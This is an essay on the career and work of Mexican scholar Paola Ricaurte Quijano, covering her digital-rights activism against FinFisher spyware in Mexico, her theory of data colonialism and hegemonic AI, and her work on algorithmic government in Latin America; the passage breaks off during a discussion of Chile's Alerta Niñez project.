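# Paola Ricaurte Quijano: career, main works and collaborators

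## Education, teaching and digital rights work in Mexico before 2018

Paola Ricaurte Quijano is a media scholar at the Mexico City campus of Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university. She is also a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. She is known for her feminist and decolonial critique of data and artificial intelligence. She argues that the dominant technologies reproduce inequalities between men and women, between races and between countries, many of which date back to colonial rule.

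The critique depends on two ideas. Datafication means turning activities, people and things into data that someone can store, analyse and sell. A bus ride paid for by card leaves a record of who travelled, where and when, and that record may be worth money to a company unconnected with the bus. The coloniality of power, a concept of the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, holds that colonial hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge outlast colonial rule. A country that has been independent for two centuries may still rank its people, their work and their learning much as the colony did. Ricaurte brought the two ideas together in a 2019 article. She came to them through linguistics, research on social media and a long fight over government spyware.

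### Degrees and posts

Ricaurte was born in Bogotá to Ecuadorian parents. She went to high school in Barcelona and then studied journalism in Russia, but never worked in the field, according to *What's Reflected Online Is Not a Mirror of Who We Are*, a profile in her university's science magazine, TecScience. Her CV from around the end of 2014 lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in journalism from the Peoples' Friendship University of Russia, both dated 1993.

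Sources differ on the subject of her master's degree. Tecnológico de Monterrey's staff page, *Ricaurte-Quijano, Paola*, lists international journalism for both of her degrees. In *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Paola Ricuarte Quijano*, a 2018 interview, Meisenzahl and Chen introduce her as holding a master's in Latin American studies. Journalism is the safer reading because her own CV is the most first-hand of the three sources and she mentions only journalism in the interview.

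Ricaurte began working at Tecnológico de Monterrey in 1998, in what her CV calls the department of communication and digital art, and has stayed with the university. In 2001 she was a visiting instructor in modern languages and intercultural studies at Western Kentucky University. She received her doctorate in language sciences in 2009 from the Escuela Nacional de Antropología e Historia (ENAH), Mexico's national school of anthropology and history. Her thesis, "Migration, Memory and Signification", is about how Latin American immigrants in the United States construct and reconstruct memory. She used semiotics, the study of how signs carry meaning, and discourse analysis, the study of how people use language to present the world and their own place in it. She taught both subjects in Mexico City, along with courses on media, intercultural communication, and ideology and power.

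In 2011–12, Ricaurte spent a year as a visiting researcher at the University of Maryland's Latin American Studies Center, where she turned again to migrants, this time with a more practical purpose. Well before feminist technology became her subject, she ran a project with two local organisations, CASA de Maryland and Mary's Center, that trained a group of undocumented Latina immigrants around Langley Park in digital skills for work and daily life.

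### Social media, elections and Wikipedia

Ricaurte told Meisenzahl and Chen that she turned to digital culture around 2008 because she wanted to understand what young people were doing on social media. Her CV lists a project on election campaigns and the internet in Mexico in 2009, one on Twitter as a tool of political participation in 2010–12, and a longer one on participation, technology and democracy that began in 2011. In 2012 she published "Twitter y el simulacro político" (Twitter and the political simulacrum) in *Revista Mexicana de Comunicación*. The article's title suggests more skepticism about the platform than the name of the Twitter project does.

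Ricaurte also worked on education. For 2014–15 she listed a project on peer pedagogy, in which students learn from one another, and a second called Wiki Learning, with Leigh Thelmadatter and Lourdes Epstein, on learning in open digital environments. She volunteered with Wikimedia groups, the communities around Wikipedia and its sister projects, and with groups that promote free software and open knowledge.

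The first issue of *Virtualis* (2010), a journal on the information society, lists Ricaurte on its editorial board with María Elena Meneses and Jacob Bañuelos. Her books from these years were collaborations. She edited the two volumes of *Pensar digital* (Thinking Digital, 2012) with Meneses, Bañuelos and E. Tamés. She and Octavio Islas edited *Investigar las redes sociales* (Researching Social Networks), published in July 2013. She wrote its chapter on citizen networks as a new public sphere and, with B. Gandlgruber, another on how social networks affect economic and political development.

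### From the daycare fire to the FinFisher petition

By then she had been an activist for several years. In 2009 a daycare centre burned in Mexico and, by her account, 50 children died. Supporting the parents was the first common cause of the digital rights collective she belonged to, followed later by marriage equality and mobility rights.

She did not name the collective in the interview, but her staff page lists her as a former member of two, ContingenteMX and Enjambre Digital. Enjambre Digital grew out of ContingenteMX in 2014, as activists specialised in defence and mobilisation, according to the group's own description in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Enjambre*. The description lists Internet Para Todos (Internet for All) among its members' campaigns. In 2013 that campaign gathered more than 200,000 signatures and became the first citizens' initiative with legal standing to reach the Mexican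 Congress. In 2015 the members produced videos and other material for a petition to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights on the 2009 daycare case. The description credits no individuals, so Ricaurte's part in each campaign is unclear.

The collective took up surveillance once its members noticed how much the state was spending on it. In March 2013 the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, scanned the internet for servers running FinFisher, a spying program made by Gamma International. It linked two of them to the Mexican internet providers UniNet and Iusacell. According to Global Voices Advox's *Mexico* (2013), FinFisher infects a device when its owner clicks a link or installs a fake update, and it often collects far more than a criminal investigation needs. Its operator can read messages, collect passwords and switch on the camera and microphone.

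Avila (2013), who translated the Toronto findings and passed them to Mexican human rights groups and technology collectives, describes what happened next in *Cyber Stewards Network and Local Activists Investigate FinFisher in Mexico*. On 20 June, ContingenteMX and two other associations, Propuesta Cívica and Al Consumidor, asked the federal data protection authority, IFAI, to investigate the internet providers rather than the government. The law gave them little choice. According to GISWatch's *The FinFisher case*, Mexico's data protection statute covered only companies and individuals, and IFAI had no procedure for a case of government surveillance.

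Despite that weakness, the petition moved quickly, and on 3 July the standing committee of Congress urged IFAI to act. Three days later an activist group, YoSoyRed, published a leaked contract under which the Attorney General's Office had bought the program from a Mexican reseller, Obses. Avila put the price at up to 15.5 million US dollars. GISWatch, citing the newspaper *Reforma*, reported a similar total, with about 8 million for FinFisher and 7 million for a separate tracking system. UniNet said it was not responsible for what its clients ran, and Iusacell said the program was not on its servers. IFAI fined Obses 1,295,200 pesos (about 100,000 dollars) for withholding information, not for spying. The fine was less than one per cent of what the reseller had charged. In September the Citizen Lab found that the servers were still running.

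Ricaurte helped publicize the case. GISWatch cites two of her posts on ContingenteMX's site from that summer, one calling on IFAI to open its investigation and one announcing that the British group Privacy International had backed the request. She also told Meisenzahl and Chen about a report on state spyware that "we published" in 2013, but she did not give its title, and it is not among the selected publications in her CV. It may be the press release on the progress of the FinFisher inquiries that ContingenteMX issued that October.

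In the interview she also said that the government was using such software against journalists, lawyers and human rights defenders. The 2013 documents establish the purchase but contain less evidence of the software's use. One group of activists reported traces of FinFisher on their phones and computers, while Privacy International cautioned in its letter supporting the petition that a server in a country does not prove that the country's own agencies operate it.

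### "Sociedades de control"

*Sociedades de control* (Societies of Control), published in August 2014 in *Teknokultura*, a Spanish journal of digital culture and social movements, gave a fuller account. Ricaurte Quijano, a communication scholar, wrote it with Nájera, a technologist who had worked with free software organisations, and Robles Maloof, a human rights lawyer. They examined the FinFisher affair alongside new laws, arrests and website closures, and asked what kind of power these had in common.

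They took their theory from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote that older societies disciplined people by enclosing them in schools, factories and prisons, whereas a society of control follows them everywhere through computers. They also drew on the political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who held that people internalize this control. They argued that the Mexican state wants to watch its citizens but does not own the networks they talk on, so it forms an alliance with the telecommunications companies that do. In their account, laws and appeals to security make this alliance seem legitimate, and legal protection of privacy loses much of its force because users have already given up their personal data in exchange for services.

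On 1 December 2012 police and demonstrators clashed at the inauguration of President Enrique Peña Nieto, and activists collected evidence of police violence on a website, 1dmx.org. A year later the American hosting company GoDaddy took the site down and told its owners that the Mexican authorities had requested it. The collective held a press conference and started a Twitter campaign, and the site came back without explanation. In the southern state of Chiapas, police arrested Héctor Bautista, webmaster of a site that had criticised the state's debt, on what the article calls false charges of child pornography. He was free after 40 days. Gustavo Maldonado, who had called protests over water in the same state, spent 90 days in detention on a drug charge. The collectives also fought the telecommunications law of July 2014 in the streets and online, but legislators passed it with only minor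 changes.

The article is testimony by participants. Both of Ricaurte Quijano's co-authors signed it as members of ContingenteMX, and the three inferred from the order of events that public pressure had restored 1dmx.org. Some of their claims about FinFisher went beyond the record. They placed both servers in Mexico, although Iusacell had located its own in Malaysia, and they wrote that Obses had sold those same servers to several ministries, although the leaked contract showed one purchase by one office. The article is strongest as a description of method. Ricaurte Quijano and her colleagues used their cases to identify what a small group needs to contest surveillance: documents that will stand as evidence, people who can explain the technology, people who can argue the law, and publicity.

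### Bots and the 2018 elections

In 2013, John-Paul Verkamp and Minaxi Gupta of Indiana University showed that automated Twitter accounts, or bots, had flooded protest hashtags in Mexico, as well as in China, Russia and Syria, until the protesters' own messages were hard to find. In the article, Ricaurte and her co-authors interpreted this as indirect censorship.

Ricaurte told Meisenzahl and Chen that some years later her group adapted Botometer, a bot detector also from Indiana University, into Spanish for voters to use during the election campaigns, to make it harder for parties to manipulate people. The tool is probably Atrapabot (roughly, "catch a bot"). Tec de Monterrey's announcement, *Descubre si interactúas con un humano o con un bot*, describes Atrapabot as a joint project of the university's Openlabs project and Enjambre Digital, in alliance with the Institute for Technology and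 Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) and a group called AppCívico, for the 2018 elections in Latin America. The announcement mentions neither Ricaurte nor Botometer. Cerqueira (2020), in *Toolkit Proyecto Atrapabot*, a later manual from ITS Rio, credits only that institute and another Brazilian one, and treats Botometer as a separate tool. The announcement is closer in time to the event and supports the Mexican share in the work, but only Ricaurte's account links the tool to Botometer.

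Users entered the name of a Twitter account, and the program estimated the percentage probability that the account was automated. It based the estimate on factors such as the sentiment of the posts, their frequency and the intervals between them. In the manual, Cerqueira runs his own account through the program and scores 28 per cent, which counts as low. Readers may use such a score to avoid a suspicious account, but they cannot learn from it who is behind the account or who is paying.

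### Data, gender and colonial power in the early writing

Ricaurte was already using much of her later vocabulary by the end of 2015, when she edited an issue of *Teknokultura* on Latin America after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the United States. In her introduction, *Desafíos de la acción colectiva en la era post-Snowden* (Challenges of Collective Action in the Post-Snowden Era), Ricaurte (2015) called personal data a new form of capital and wrote of their mass "extraction" by companies. She described a kind of surveillance that reduces the person to a representation in data, an idea close to datafication, though she did not use that word. She saw surveillance as an assemblage of devices, laws, money and stories, and listed technological sovereignty, the control of a community or country over its own technology, among the possible forms of resistance.

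Ricaurte also addressed inequality between countries, writing that Latin Americans were exposed to surveillance both by their own governments and by two United States agencies, the National Security Agency and the Drug Enforcement Administration. She argued that governments in the region watched people mainly for political ends, since spending on surveillance had not reduced crime while activists and journalists were still being persecuted. However, waste or corruption would also explain why expensive equipment catches no criminals, and she herself asked what becomes of surveillance inside a corrupt system.

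The 2014 article does not cite Aníbal Quijano. It says that the state had "colonised" Twitter, but in the sense of occupying the platform, and does not connect this to colonial history. The theory came from Europe and the United States, and the technology discussed was spyware and data analysis, not artificial intelligence. Gender received little attention. In 2015 Ricaurte asked, among several other questions, what place gender had in the surveillance of bodies, but she went on to discuss fingerprints and facial recognition without answering it.

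She described much the same order of events to TecScience, saying that she came out of the free software and open culture movements and adding, "And then the feminist wave hit me too." Her turn to feminism seems to date from about 2016, when she met groups of young women in Mexico who were teaching other women to protect themselves online and in the street. She told Meisenzahl and Chen that meeting them was "a real revelation", and she proposed to collect their stories when she applied to Harvard.

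## The Harvard fellowship, the 2019 article on data and the work with Couldry and Mejias

In 2018 Ricaurte held two fellowships in the United States. One was the Edmundo O'Gorman fellowship at Columbia University's Institute of Latin American Studies, according to her Tecnológico de Monterrey staff page. The other was at Harvard, where the Berkman Klein Center (2018) announced her as an incoming fellow for 2018–19. Both programmes supported the article on data that she published in 2019.

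In 2019 she became a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center, an affiliation open to academics at other universities. The list that the Center issued that June (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) also includes Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics, with whom she soon founded a network. Her staff page dates the post to 2019–2021 but also describes her as a current associate. The end date is probably out of date, because the Center's own profile of her, which mentions work from 2026, still gives her the title.

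### The hackfeminist project

Her project at Harvard was about hackfeminism, a feminist practice in which women, mostly in small collectives, teach one another about technology, build it and make it safer to use. Ricaurte told Meisenzahl and Chen that in Latin America's hacker groups, maker groups and citizen labs, women's work was much less visible than men's. She planned to record the stories of hackfeminists in Mexico and Brazil, and hoped to speak to women in Argentina and Colombia. She wanted to publish the stories on an open platform and in a book, although some women preferred to keep their names or cases private.

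The small scale of their work impressed Ricaurte. They criticised patriarchy and the economic system, but they aimed at "small transformations of people", which she called micropolitics. A few women would learn together, look after one another's safety, and think about what they bought and how they lived. Ricaurte, who came from a collective that had petitioned regulators and Congress, said that activists like herself may not notice how their own habits contribute to the system they oppose.

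Her profile at the Center mentions neither the platform nor the book. A related publication, *Tecnoafecciones* (Ricaurte Quijano, Cortés and colleagues, 2020), appeared after a hackfeminist gathering in San Cristóbal, Chiapas, in July 2019 and took up its theme, a politics of shared responsibility. Ricaurte was also a reader for a later doctoral thesis, *Hagámoslo juntas (DIT)* (Briones Medina, 2022), which studied the women who pioneered hackfeminism in Mexico.

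### The 2019 article

Ricaurte published *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* (2019) in a special issue of the journal *Television & New Media* on "Big Data from the South". In the issue's introduction, *Big Data from the South(s)*, Milan and Treré (2019) criticise "data universalism", the habit of discussing datafication as if history and place made no difference to it.

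An epistemology is an account of what counts as knowledge and how people acquire it. The one Ricaurte criticises assumes that data reflect reality, that analysing data yields the most valuable and accurate knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions about the world. She disputes all three assumptions by examining what this way of producing knowledge does to people, rather than by looking for errors in each. She argues that it concentrates capital, extends surveillance and continues colonisation. In her abstract she calls it "the violent imposition of ways of being, thinking, and feeling".

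She adapts Aníbal Quijano's concept of the coloniality of power to show how this works. Quijano wrote about control over labour, sex, authority and knowledge. Ricaurte keeps these and treats nature and technology as separate categories.

| Dimension | What Ricaurte includes |
|---|---|
| Economy | Data extractivism, new markets for data, the labour of producing and processing data |
| Politics | Corporate capture of the state, laws that reach across borders, institutions |
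| Knowledge | Who produces and owns knowledge, and who chooses the categories |
| Being and feeling | Gender, sexuality, race, language, the body, emotions, desires |
| Nature | Land, water, air, biodiversity, energy |
| Sociotechnical systems | Software, hardware, algorithms, artificial intelligence, data centres |

Data extractivism means treating everything as a source of data, much as a mining company treats land as a source of ore. Besides the personal data that people leave on social media, Ricaurte includes readings from household objects, biological data, and data on roads, water and energy. She adds that anyone who refuses to generate data risks exclusion from ordinary life.

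She then follows data through four stages: collection, storage and access, analysis, and use. Facebook and Apple collect data, as do the spyware makers NSO Group and Gamma International, the company behind FinFisher. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud store data, and firms such as IBM and Palantir analyse them. The clients in the last stage are governments, businesses, agencies and universities. The scheme connects her earlier work on spyware with the everyday business of the large platforms, but it also obscures a difference in consent. An iPhone owner has at least agreed to Apple's terms, whereas a person with FinFisher on their phone usually doesn't know it is there.

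Besides being buyers, governments in this account write the laws, draw up digital agendas, train the workforce and bring artificial intelligence into public administration. Ricaurte calls part of the result internal colonisation, a term she takes from the Mexican sociologist Pablo González Casanova. It refers to domination within a country by its own officials, experts and universities. Her example is digital inclusion. She argues that connecting an indigenous community to the internet, which a government may see as a plain benefit, also makes it possible to extract data from people who had been out of reach. She adds that governments rarely consider the views of indigenous communities on such plans, and that nobody had assessed the consequences.

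She also rejects the proposal, made by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl among others, that companies pay people for the data they supply, an idea that had some support among economists at the time. Ricaurte mentions practical difficulties without going into them, because her main objection is one of principle. Following the philosopher Michael Sandel, she argues that payment treats the sale of human life as a problem of unfair market conditions that a better market could fix. In her view, it would put everyone to work for the corporations that hold the data and leave less room for technologies built on other values. People who now give their data away might still prefer to be paid, and Ricaurte does not work out whether they would be better off. Her argument will persuade only readers who already agree that some parts of life should not be for sale.

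### The femicide map

Ricaurte's Mexican example is about a shortage of data. She cites 119,569 homicides and 22,983 disappearances recorded in the first five years of Enrique Peña Nieto's presidency. A national survey found that 93.6 per cent of crimes in 2016 were either not reported or not investigated. Yet Mexico had an international reputation for open government, which Ricaurte describes as a mask.

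María Salguero, a geophysicist and activist, was mapping femicides, or killings of women because they are women, in Mexico since 2016. Every day she searched the press for cases and entered them on an open mapping platform. She recorded the victim's age group, her relationship to the killer, the manner of death, the scene and the status of the case, using categories from a United Nations protocol for investigating such killings. In January 2018 the official figure was 1,500, while Salguero's map had more than 3,800 cases. Her map was incomplete too, because it could include only deaths that the press had reported.

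*Epistemologias de dados, colonialidade do poder e resistência*, the Portuguese version of the article, gives several reasons for such gaps. Mexico has no comprehensive policy for collecting data. Some institutions fail to record facts, or withhold them, to hide corruption and abuses. Other figures are wrong or come out years late. Some of these failures are deliberate and others come from incapacity, and Ricaurte does not say how much each affects the femicide figures. The state benefits either way, because when it does not count a killing as a femicide, the family has less evidence to bring to court and the public cannot see how common such killings are. Missing data is in this sense a form of power, and it can coexist with intense surveillance. A government may hold extensive data from a journalist's phone while having very little on the women who die in its territory.

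The gap between the two counts is not a reliable measure of concealment, however, because Salguero included "probable" femicides, and a prosecutor may class the same death as an ordinary homicide. Ricaurte does not give the legal definition or the period behind the official figure, so some of the difference of 2,300 may come from classification. That would not refute her point, because the choice of categories is one of the powers in her model.

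The example supports what she writes about the state, gender and knowledge. It gives little support to the economic part of her argument, since no company in the story extracts data for profit, and it leaves most of the steps from collecting data to using it untested. It also fits poorly with her opening, because Salguero's map matters only if it reflects reality better than the official figures do, and it was made in the hope that better data will lead to better decisions. Ricaurte seems to object mainly to who collects data, about whom and for what purpose. She praises the map for using data to pursue justice, and ends by calling for technological sovereignty and for people to have more control over their own data.

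### Data colonialism and its critics

Couldry and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, published an article on data colonialism in the same issue. They argued that capturing human life as data continues colonial appropriation by new means. European empires took land, labour and minerals, and this wealth helped to create industrial capitalism. Companies now take data about people's social lives, and Couldry and Mejias expect this to lay the ground for a new stage of capitalism.

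Ricaurte's article largely extends this thesis. She cites Couldry and Mejias from her first pages and, like them, relies on Aníbal Quijano. She borrows their idea of "data relations", the human relationships that allow companies to extract data for sale, and widens it to include exchanges between people and objects and among objects. Her main additions are gender and internal colonisation. Couldry and Mejias focus on corporations and a global process, while Ricaurte examines what happens inside one country, where a government buys the technology and poor women and indigenous communities bear much of the harm.

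Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, single out her analysis of violence against the knowledge of women, indigenous peoples and ethnic groups. They also cite her article, alongside their own work, for the claim that data extraction is a historic new phase of colonialism. Her article doesn't quite match that claim. Ricaurte does write of new forms of colonisation, but she opens her abstract by saying that data systems "amplify historical forms of colonization", which suggests old hierarchies growing stronger more than a new era.

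Her attention to the state helps answer a common criticism. According to Couldry and Mejias, the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 that loose talk of colonialism reduces formerly colonised countries to victims of outside power. In Ricaurte's account, Mexican officials and academics make their own choices, which are often bad. Milan and Treré had written of the South as a place of resistance and creativity, and she similarly replied that governments and experts there also adopt the dominant view of data.

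The main objection is that "colonialism" is the wrong word. In *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, the closing commentary in the special issue, Segura and Waisbord (2019) argue that colonialism is unthinkable without physical violence. They contrast empires, which had armies and slaves, with technology companies, which obtain data by insidious and deceptive means. Couldry and Mejias had compared a website's terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to indigenous people to demand their submission. Segura and Waisbord find the comparison far-fetched because nobody could decline the Spanish terms. They prefer phrases such as "data extractivism".

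Segura and Waisbord's second argument is about who is online. In 2015 only 54.4 per cent of Latin Americans used the internet. They reason that if companies and states wanted data from everyone, they would have connected more people by then. They conclude that under digital capitalism, companies and states pick the populations that interest them and ignore the rest.

Couldry and Mejias answer that the core of colonialism was a claim by a few to the world's resources, which they justified as reason and progress, and that violence was one of its methods. Colonial rule itself came to depend less on force and more on law and scientific data collection, so the lack of physical violence today shows only that dispossession can take several forms. On access, they point out that American companies are helping to build internet connections in poorer countries and are offering machine learning to Latin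 American welfare systems. In *Tierra Común interview*, Couldry told Scott that the first colonisers had no existing social relations to build on and so needed force or lies, whereas today two centuries of capitalism have accustomed people to giving things up.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the comparison ignores history, but it is less convincing as a definition. If seizing resources on a vast scale is enough, many extractive industries would count as colonial, and "data extractivism" would describe most of the same facts and require less proof. The stronger word, "colonial", adds the claim that the gains and losses follow patterns set over five centuries. That claim needs evidence from particular countries, which work like Ricaurte's could help provide.

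When they raise the objection, Segura and Waisbord name Couldry and Mejias and two other contributions to the issue as users of the term. They mention Ricaurte only for her example of activism against gender violence. But the objection applies to her as well, perhaps with more force, because she calls the imposition violent without the qualifications that Couldry and Mejias make. The Mexican case only partly answers it, because the violence there is physical and committed by killers, and the state's handling of data helps to hide it.

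Segura and Waisbord disagree with Ricaurte about internet access. They see a village without it as excluded, whereas she thinks that connecting the village on the usual terms may colonise it again. Both could be true of the same village, and only research on what happened after it was connected would show which mattered more. Segura and Waisbord also doubt that activism in the region has to rest on decolonial thinking, since much of it uses international human rights law. Salguero's map, which uses United Nations categories, seems to support them.

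*Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* had 242 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, on 6 February 2026, according to Tecnológico de Monterrey. The Brazilian journal *Dispositiva* published a Portuguese translation in 2023. The translators, Carlos d'Andréa, Silvia DalBen Furtado and Ana Cristina Gontijo, made their first draft with DeepL, an AI translation tool.

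### Tierra Común

The cost of flights within Latin America led Ricaurte, Couldry and Mejias to formalize their collaboration. According to Couldry's interview with Scott, Ricaurte hosted a talk on data colonialism that he and Mejias gave in Mexico City in November 2019. Couldry told her he wanted to give more talks in Latin America, and she replied that it would be difficult because she and her colleagues could not afford to fly within the region. That evening they thought of a website where people could hold events locally and share the recordings.

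They considered calling it Tierras Nuevas (New Lands) but decided this sounded too colonial and chose Tierra Común (Common Earth). Couldry began building the site in late March 2020 with Anthony Kelly, a web developer who had just finished a doctorate at the London School of Economics. By then the pandemic had stopped everyone from travelling. When Couldry spoke to Scott, the network had about 30 members, most of them in Latin America, and had held its first event, in Bogotá. He described the network as the idea of "two Mexicans and one English person". The network opposes the unequal distribution of resources, but he acknowledged that his own university's money had paid for the developer.

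The network was also concerned with language. In March 2022 it held an online conversation with Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab. The lab published a text on decolonising data that followed from the conversation, with Spanish and Kiswahili translations (Digital Civil Society Lab, 2023).

The network's largest joint work is *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), a book that its members and allies wrote over about a year of remote meetings. They intended it as a practical tool for citizens, communities and teachers, and the Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam published it as a free download. The first five chapters cover theory. In the first, Alejandro Mayoral Baños insists that data colonialism is "not a metaphor", and others cover racial capitalism, science, the harms of data extraction, and gender and sexuality.

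Nine stories of resistance follow, all from the Americas. They include opposition to a mine in Chiapas and to a Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile; a campaign against surveillance in Recife, Brazil; and a university class in the American Midwest that looked for alternatives to automated licence plate readers. Kruskaya Hidalgo Cordero writes about Roxy, a migrant who finds cleaning jobs through apps in the United States. Workers like her photograph a house before cleaning it, to prove what they did, and rely on other migrants to translate into English. Roxy would like an app of her own that pays fairly and provides accident insurance. Some of the stories, especially the one about the mine, are more about land, water or work than data, which broadens the movement but makes its central term less exact.

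Ricaurte wrote the closing essay. Following the Colombian scholar Adolfo Albán, she describes resistance as "re-existence", in which communities rebuild their lives on their own terms instead of only saying no. She argues that new laws and technical fixes will not be enough unless the social and economic relations behind the technology also change. She also wants resistance at every level from the macropolitical to the micropolitical, which echoes the lesson of the hackfeminists. A list of ten ways to resist follows. It starts with noticing how datafication operates in one's daily life, then covers stronger laws, justice for data workers and care for the environment, and ends by inviting readers to add their own actions. The list does not rank these or identify which have worked. A lexicon explains the network's key words, including autonomy, care and disobedience.

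Ricaurte and Couldry have continued to campaign together. The Berkman Klein Center's *Re-networking digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that both, as members of the Non-Aligned Tech Movement, signed a letter calling for more inclusive and democratic digital governance.

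## From data to AI: the articles on violence, government and harm

Ricaurte began to turn from data to artificial intelligence at Harvard. She told Carrijo and Escosteguy (2024) that she met the leaders of large technology companies there, and some of the people who built the early internet. She and others from the Global South started meeting to work out what they were doing in such a place. The meetings grew into a working group on data, AI and the production of knowledge, and she describes this as a turning point in her career.

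### The Decolonial AI Manyfesto

From 2020 to 2021 Ricaurte co-chaired the Decolonial AI Manyfesto with Sabelo Mhlambi and Jessica Fjeld, two fellows of the Berkman Klein Center. Some profiles give her too much credit; TecScience, for example, calls her "the author". Irais (2025), writing for the same university's news service, says she "helped draft" the text, and the A+ Alliance, a feminist technology coalition, says she helped convene the collective that wrote it. Both descriptions fit the Center's account of three co-chairs.

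The Manyfesto describes itself as "a provocation, a question, an opening, a dance". It calls for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures", a line that Mhlambi's interviewer quotes in Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022). Raziye Buse Çetin, a policy researcher from Turkey who was on the team, explained in Radical AI's podcast *What is Decolonial AI?* that companies and international organisations had been issuing principles for ethical AI since about 2016, most of them grounded in Western philosophy. The team wanted people to question these principles before building on them. It put "many" in the title to signal that it expected several views of decolonial AI, some of them contradictory.

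Çetin added that the team was not trying to make AI better or more inclusive, and that people should always be able to refuse it. She wondered whether much of AI would be left after decolonisation.

Mhlambi told Stanford HAI that many practitioners expect better data to fix the harms of AI. In his view, even a very precise dataset would only represent an unequal society as it is, and engineers and investors have already decided which problems AI should solve, usually without asking the people it will affect. Ricaurte makes much the same argument against relying on better data in her later articles.

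### Violence at scale

She set out her own theory in *Ethics for the majority world* (2022), an article in the journal *Media, Culture & Society*. She prefers the phrase "majority world", meaning the countries where most people live, to "Global South". She uses "hegemonic AI" to mean the dominant AI that large companies and powerful states build and control. She argues that it can inflict violence across the world through three connected processes, which she later explained in an interview with Aguiar (2024), in *Feminismos descoloniais e inteligência artificial* (Decolonial Feminisms and Artificial Intelligence).

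The first process is datafication, which she treats as extraction and dispossession, much as she did in 2019. The second is algorithmisation, in which algorithms come to mediate people's dealings with institutions and with one another. The algorithms sort people into categories that governments use to rule, and forms of knowledge that do not fit these categories disappear. The third is automation, in which governments hand decisions to these systems, mostly about people who are already marginalised, and so shed responsibility for the results.

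A welfare office might record a family's income, address and past dealings with the state, use a program to rank the family's need from those records, and stop a payment because the rank is low. If the family complained, the official could blame the program, and the programmer could blame the rules the office supplied.

An investigator could check each of these steps, but Ricaurte's conclusion is much broader. She holds that the three processes rank people and places worldwide, creating economic, social, cultural and environmental inequality, as well as inequality in whose knowledge counts. In her view, hegemonic AI therefore serves to maintain a capitalist, colonialist and patriarchal order. To connect this order with individual lives, she draws on the Brazilian critic Suely Rolnik, who studied how large political forces shape people from within, and the Black feminist sociologist Patricia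 Hill Collins, who traced oppression through structures, institutions and individuals.

In the article she calls hegemonic AI a "bio-necro-technopolitical machine". The philosopher Achille Mbembe had used "necropolitics" for the power to decide who may live and who must die. Ricaurte uses "necrotechnopolitics", a word the Berkman Klein Center says she coined, for the use of technology to decide which people and places are exposed to harm or death. She includes slower damage as well as weapons. In *AI Ethics for the majority world*, a talk based on the article, she described the minerals, energy and water that AI consumes, the badly paid labour behind it and the dumps that receive the old equipment. Her slides include a list on who bears the harm, which runs from the occupation of territory to "Death" (Ricaurte, 2023).

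Much of the evidence in the talk describes inequalities that are older than the present AI industry. She showed maps of leading universities, scientific publishing and carbon emissions. The maps support her claim that a few rich countries are in a position to control the technology, but they do not measure how much AI has added to the inequalities. Saying that AI serves to keep people marginalised is also a stronger claim than saying that it leaves marginalised people worse off. The stronger claim rests on theory, and it will not persuade a reader who doubts that societies work like machines with a purpose.

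Ricaurte's alternative comes from Yásnaya Aguilar, a linguist and activist from the Mixe people of Oaxaca. In a 2020 essay, Aguilar proposed "tequiology", technology made in the spirit of *tequio*, the communal work that members of an indigenous community do to achieve a common goal. Other parts of Latin America call this work *minga* or *mutirão*. Aguilar compared tequiology to open-source software in which everyone can take part, and she wanted its makers to aim at a dignified life instead of endless growth. Ricaurte uses the plural, tequiologies. She told Aguiar that the idea is not utopian, because communities have sustained themselves by such practices for thousands of years. She also called their ways of life humanity's only path through its present crises. The communities' survival shows that these practices work for them, but it does not show that nothing else could work.

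In May 2023, the month of the talk, Ricaurte also joined the debate over whether AI threatens human survival. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google and warned of the dangers of digital intelligence. He told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had criticised the industry earlier, were not as "existential" as his own. Gebru, Ricaurte and 14 other women and non-binary people replied in an open letter, Coding Rights' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*. They wrote that the risk is already existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum, or people who lose financial services because of a biased system. The signatories disputed who gets to define the danger, and did not discuss whether superintelligence is possible or how likely extinction is. The "existential worries" that Ricaurte described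 to TecScience were about lithium and water.

### Government by algorithm

Her next major article on AI, *Algorithmic governmentality in Latin America* (2024), is about how states in the region use the technology. She wrote it for *Big Data & Society* with Edgar Gómez-Cruz, a Mexican scholar then working in Austin, and Ignacio Siles, who works in Costa Rica. They call it a commentary and base it on theories of government and critical studies of data. Algorithmic governmentality, a term Ricaurte takes from Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, means governing society by processing large amounts of data about it.

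They begin by noting that inequality, corruption and impunity persist in Latin America whichever party is in power, and that governments use talk of innovation to justify what they do. They then argue that this way of governing rests on shared visions of a technological future, that it is a form of soft power which the United States government holds over the region, and that Latin American governments use it to automate social control and existing inequalities. In *Ruling with Algorithms?*, an account for general readers, Ricaurte Quijano pointed out that AI can serve both soft power, which works by persuasion, and hard power, which works by force, since a state may use it to guard a border or to decide who gets a public service.

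She illustrated the argument with two cases that Derechos Digitales, a Chilean digital rights organisation, had documented. In Brazil, the Ministry of Economy worked with Microsoft to match jobseekers with jobs through the national employment service. Brazilian law usually requires consent for the use of personal data, but an exception for public policy allowed Microsoft to process the jobseekers' data without asking them. The law also provides compensation for harm from automated errors, but the system had no thorough audit, so such errors would be hard to find.

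The second case was Alerta Niñez (Childhood Alert), a Chilean pilot project to predict which children were at risk of having their rights violated. Guardians had to consent, but the form did not make clear that the system would predict risks. The data came from public records, which mostly cover families already in contact with social programmes, so the system was likely to overestimate the danger to poor children and underestimate it for richer ones. The government announced an audit without disclosing the criteria or who would carry it out.

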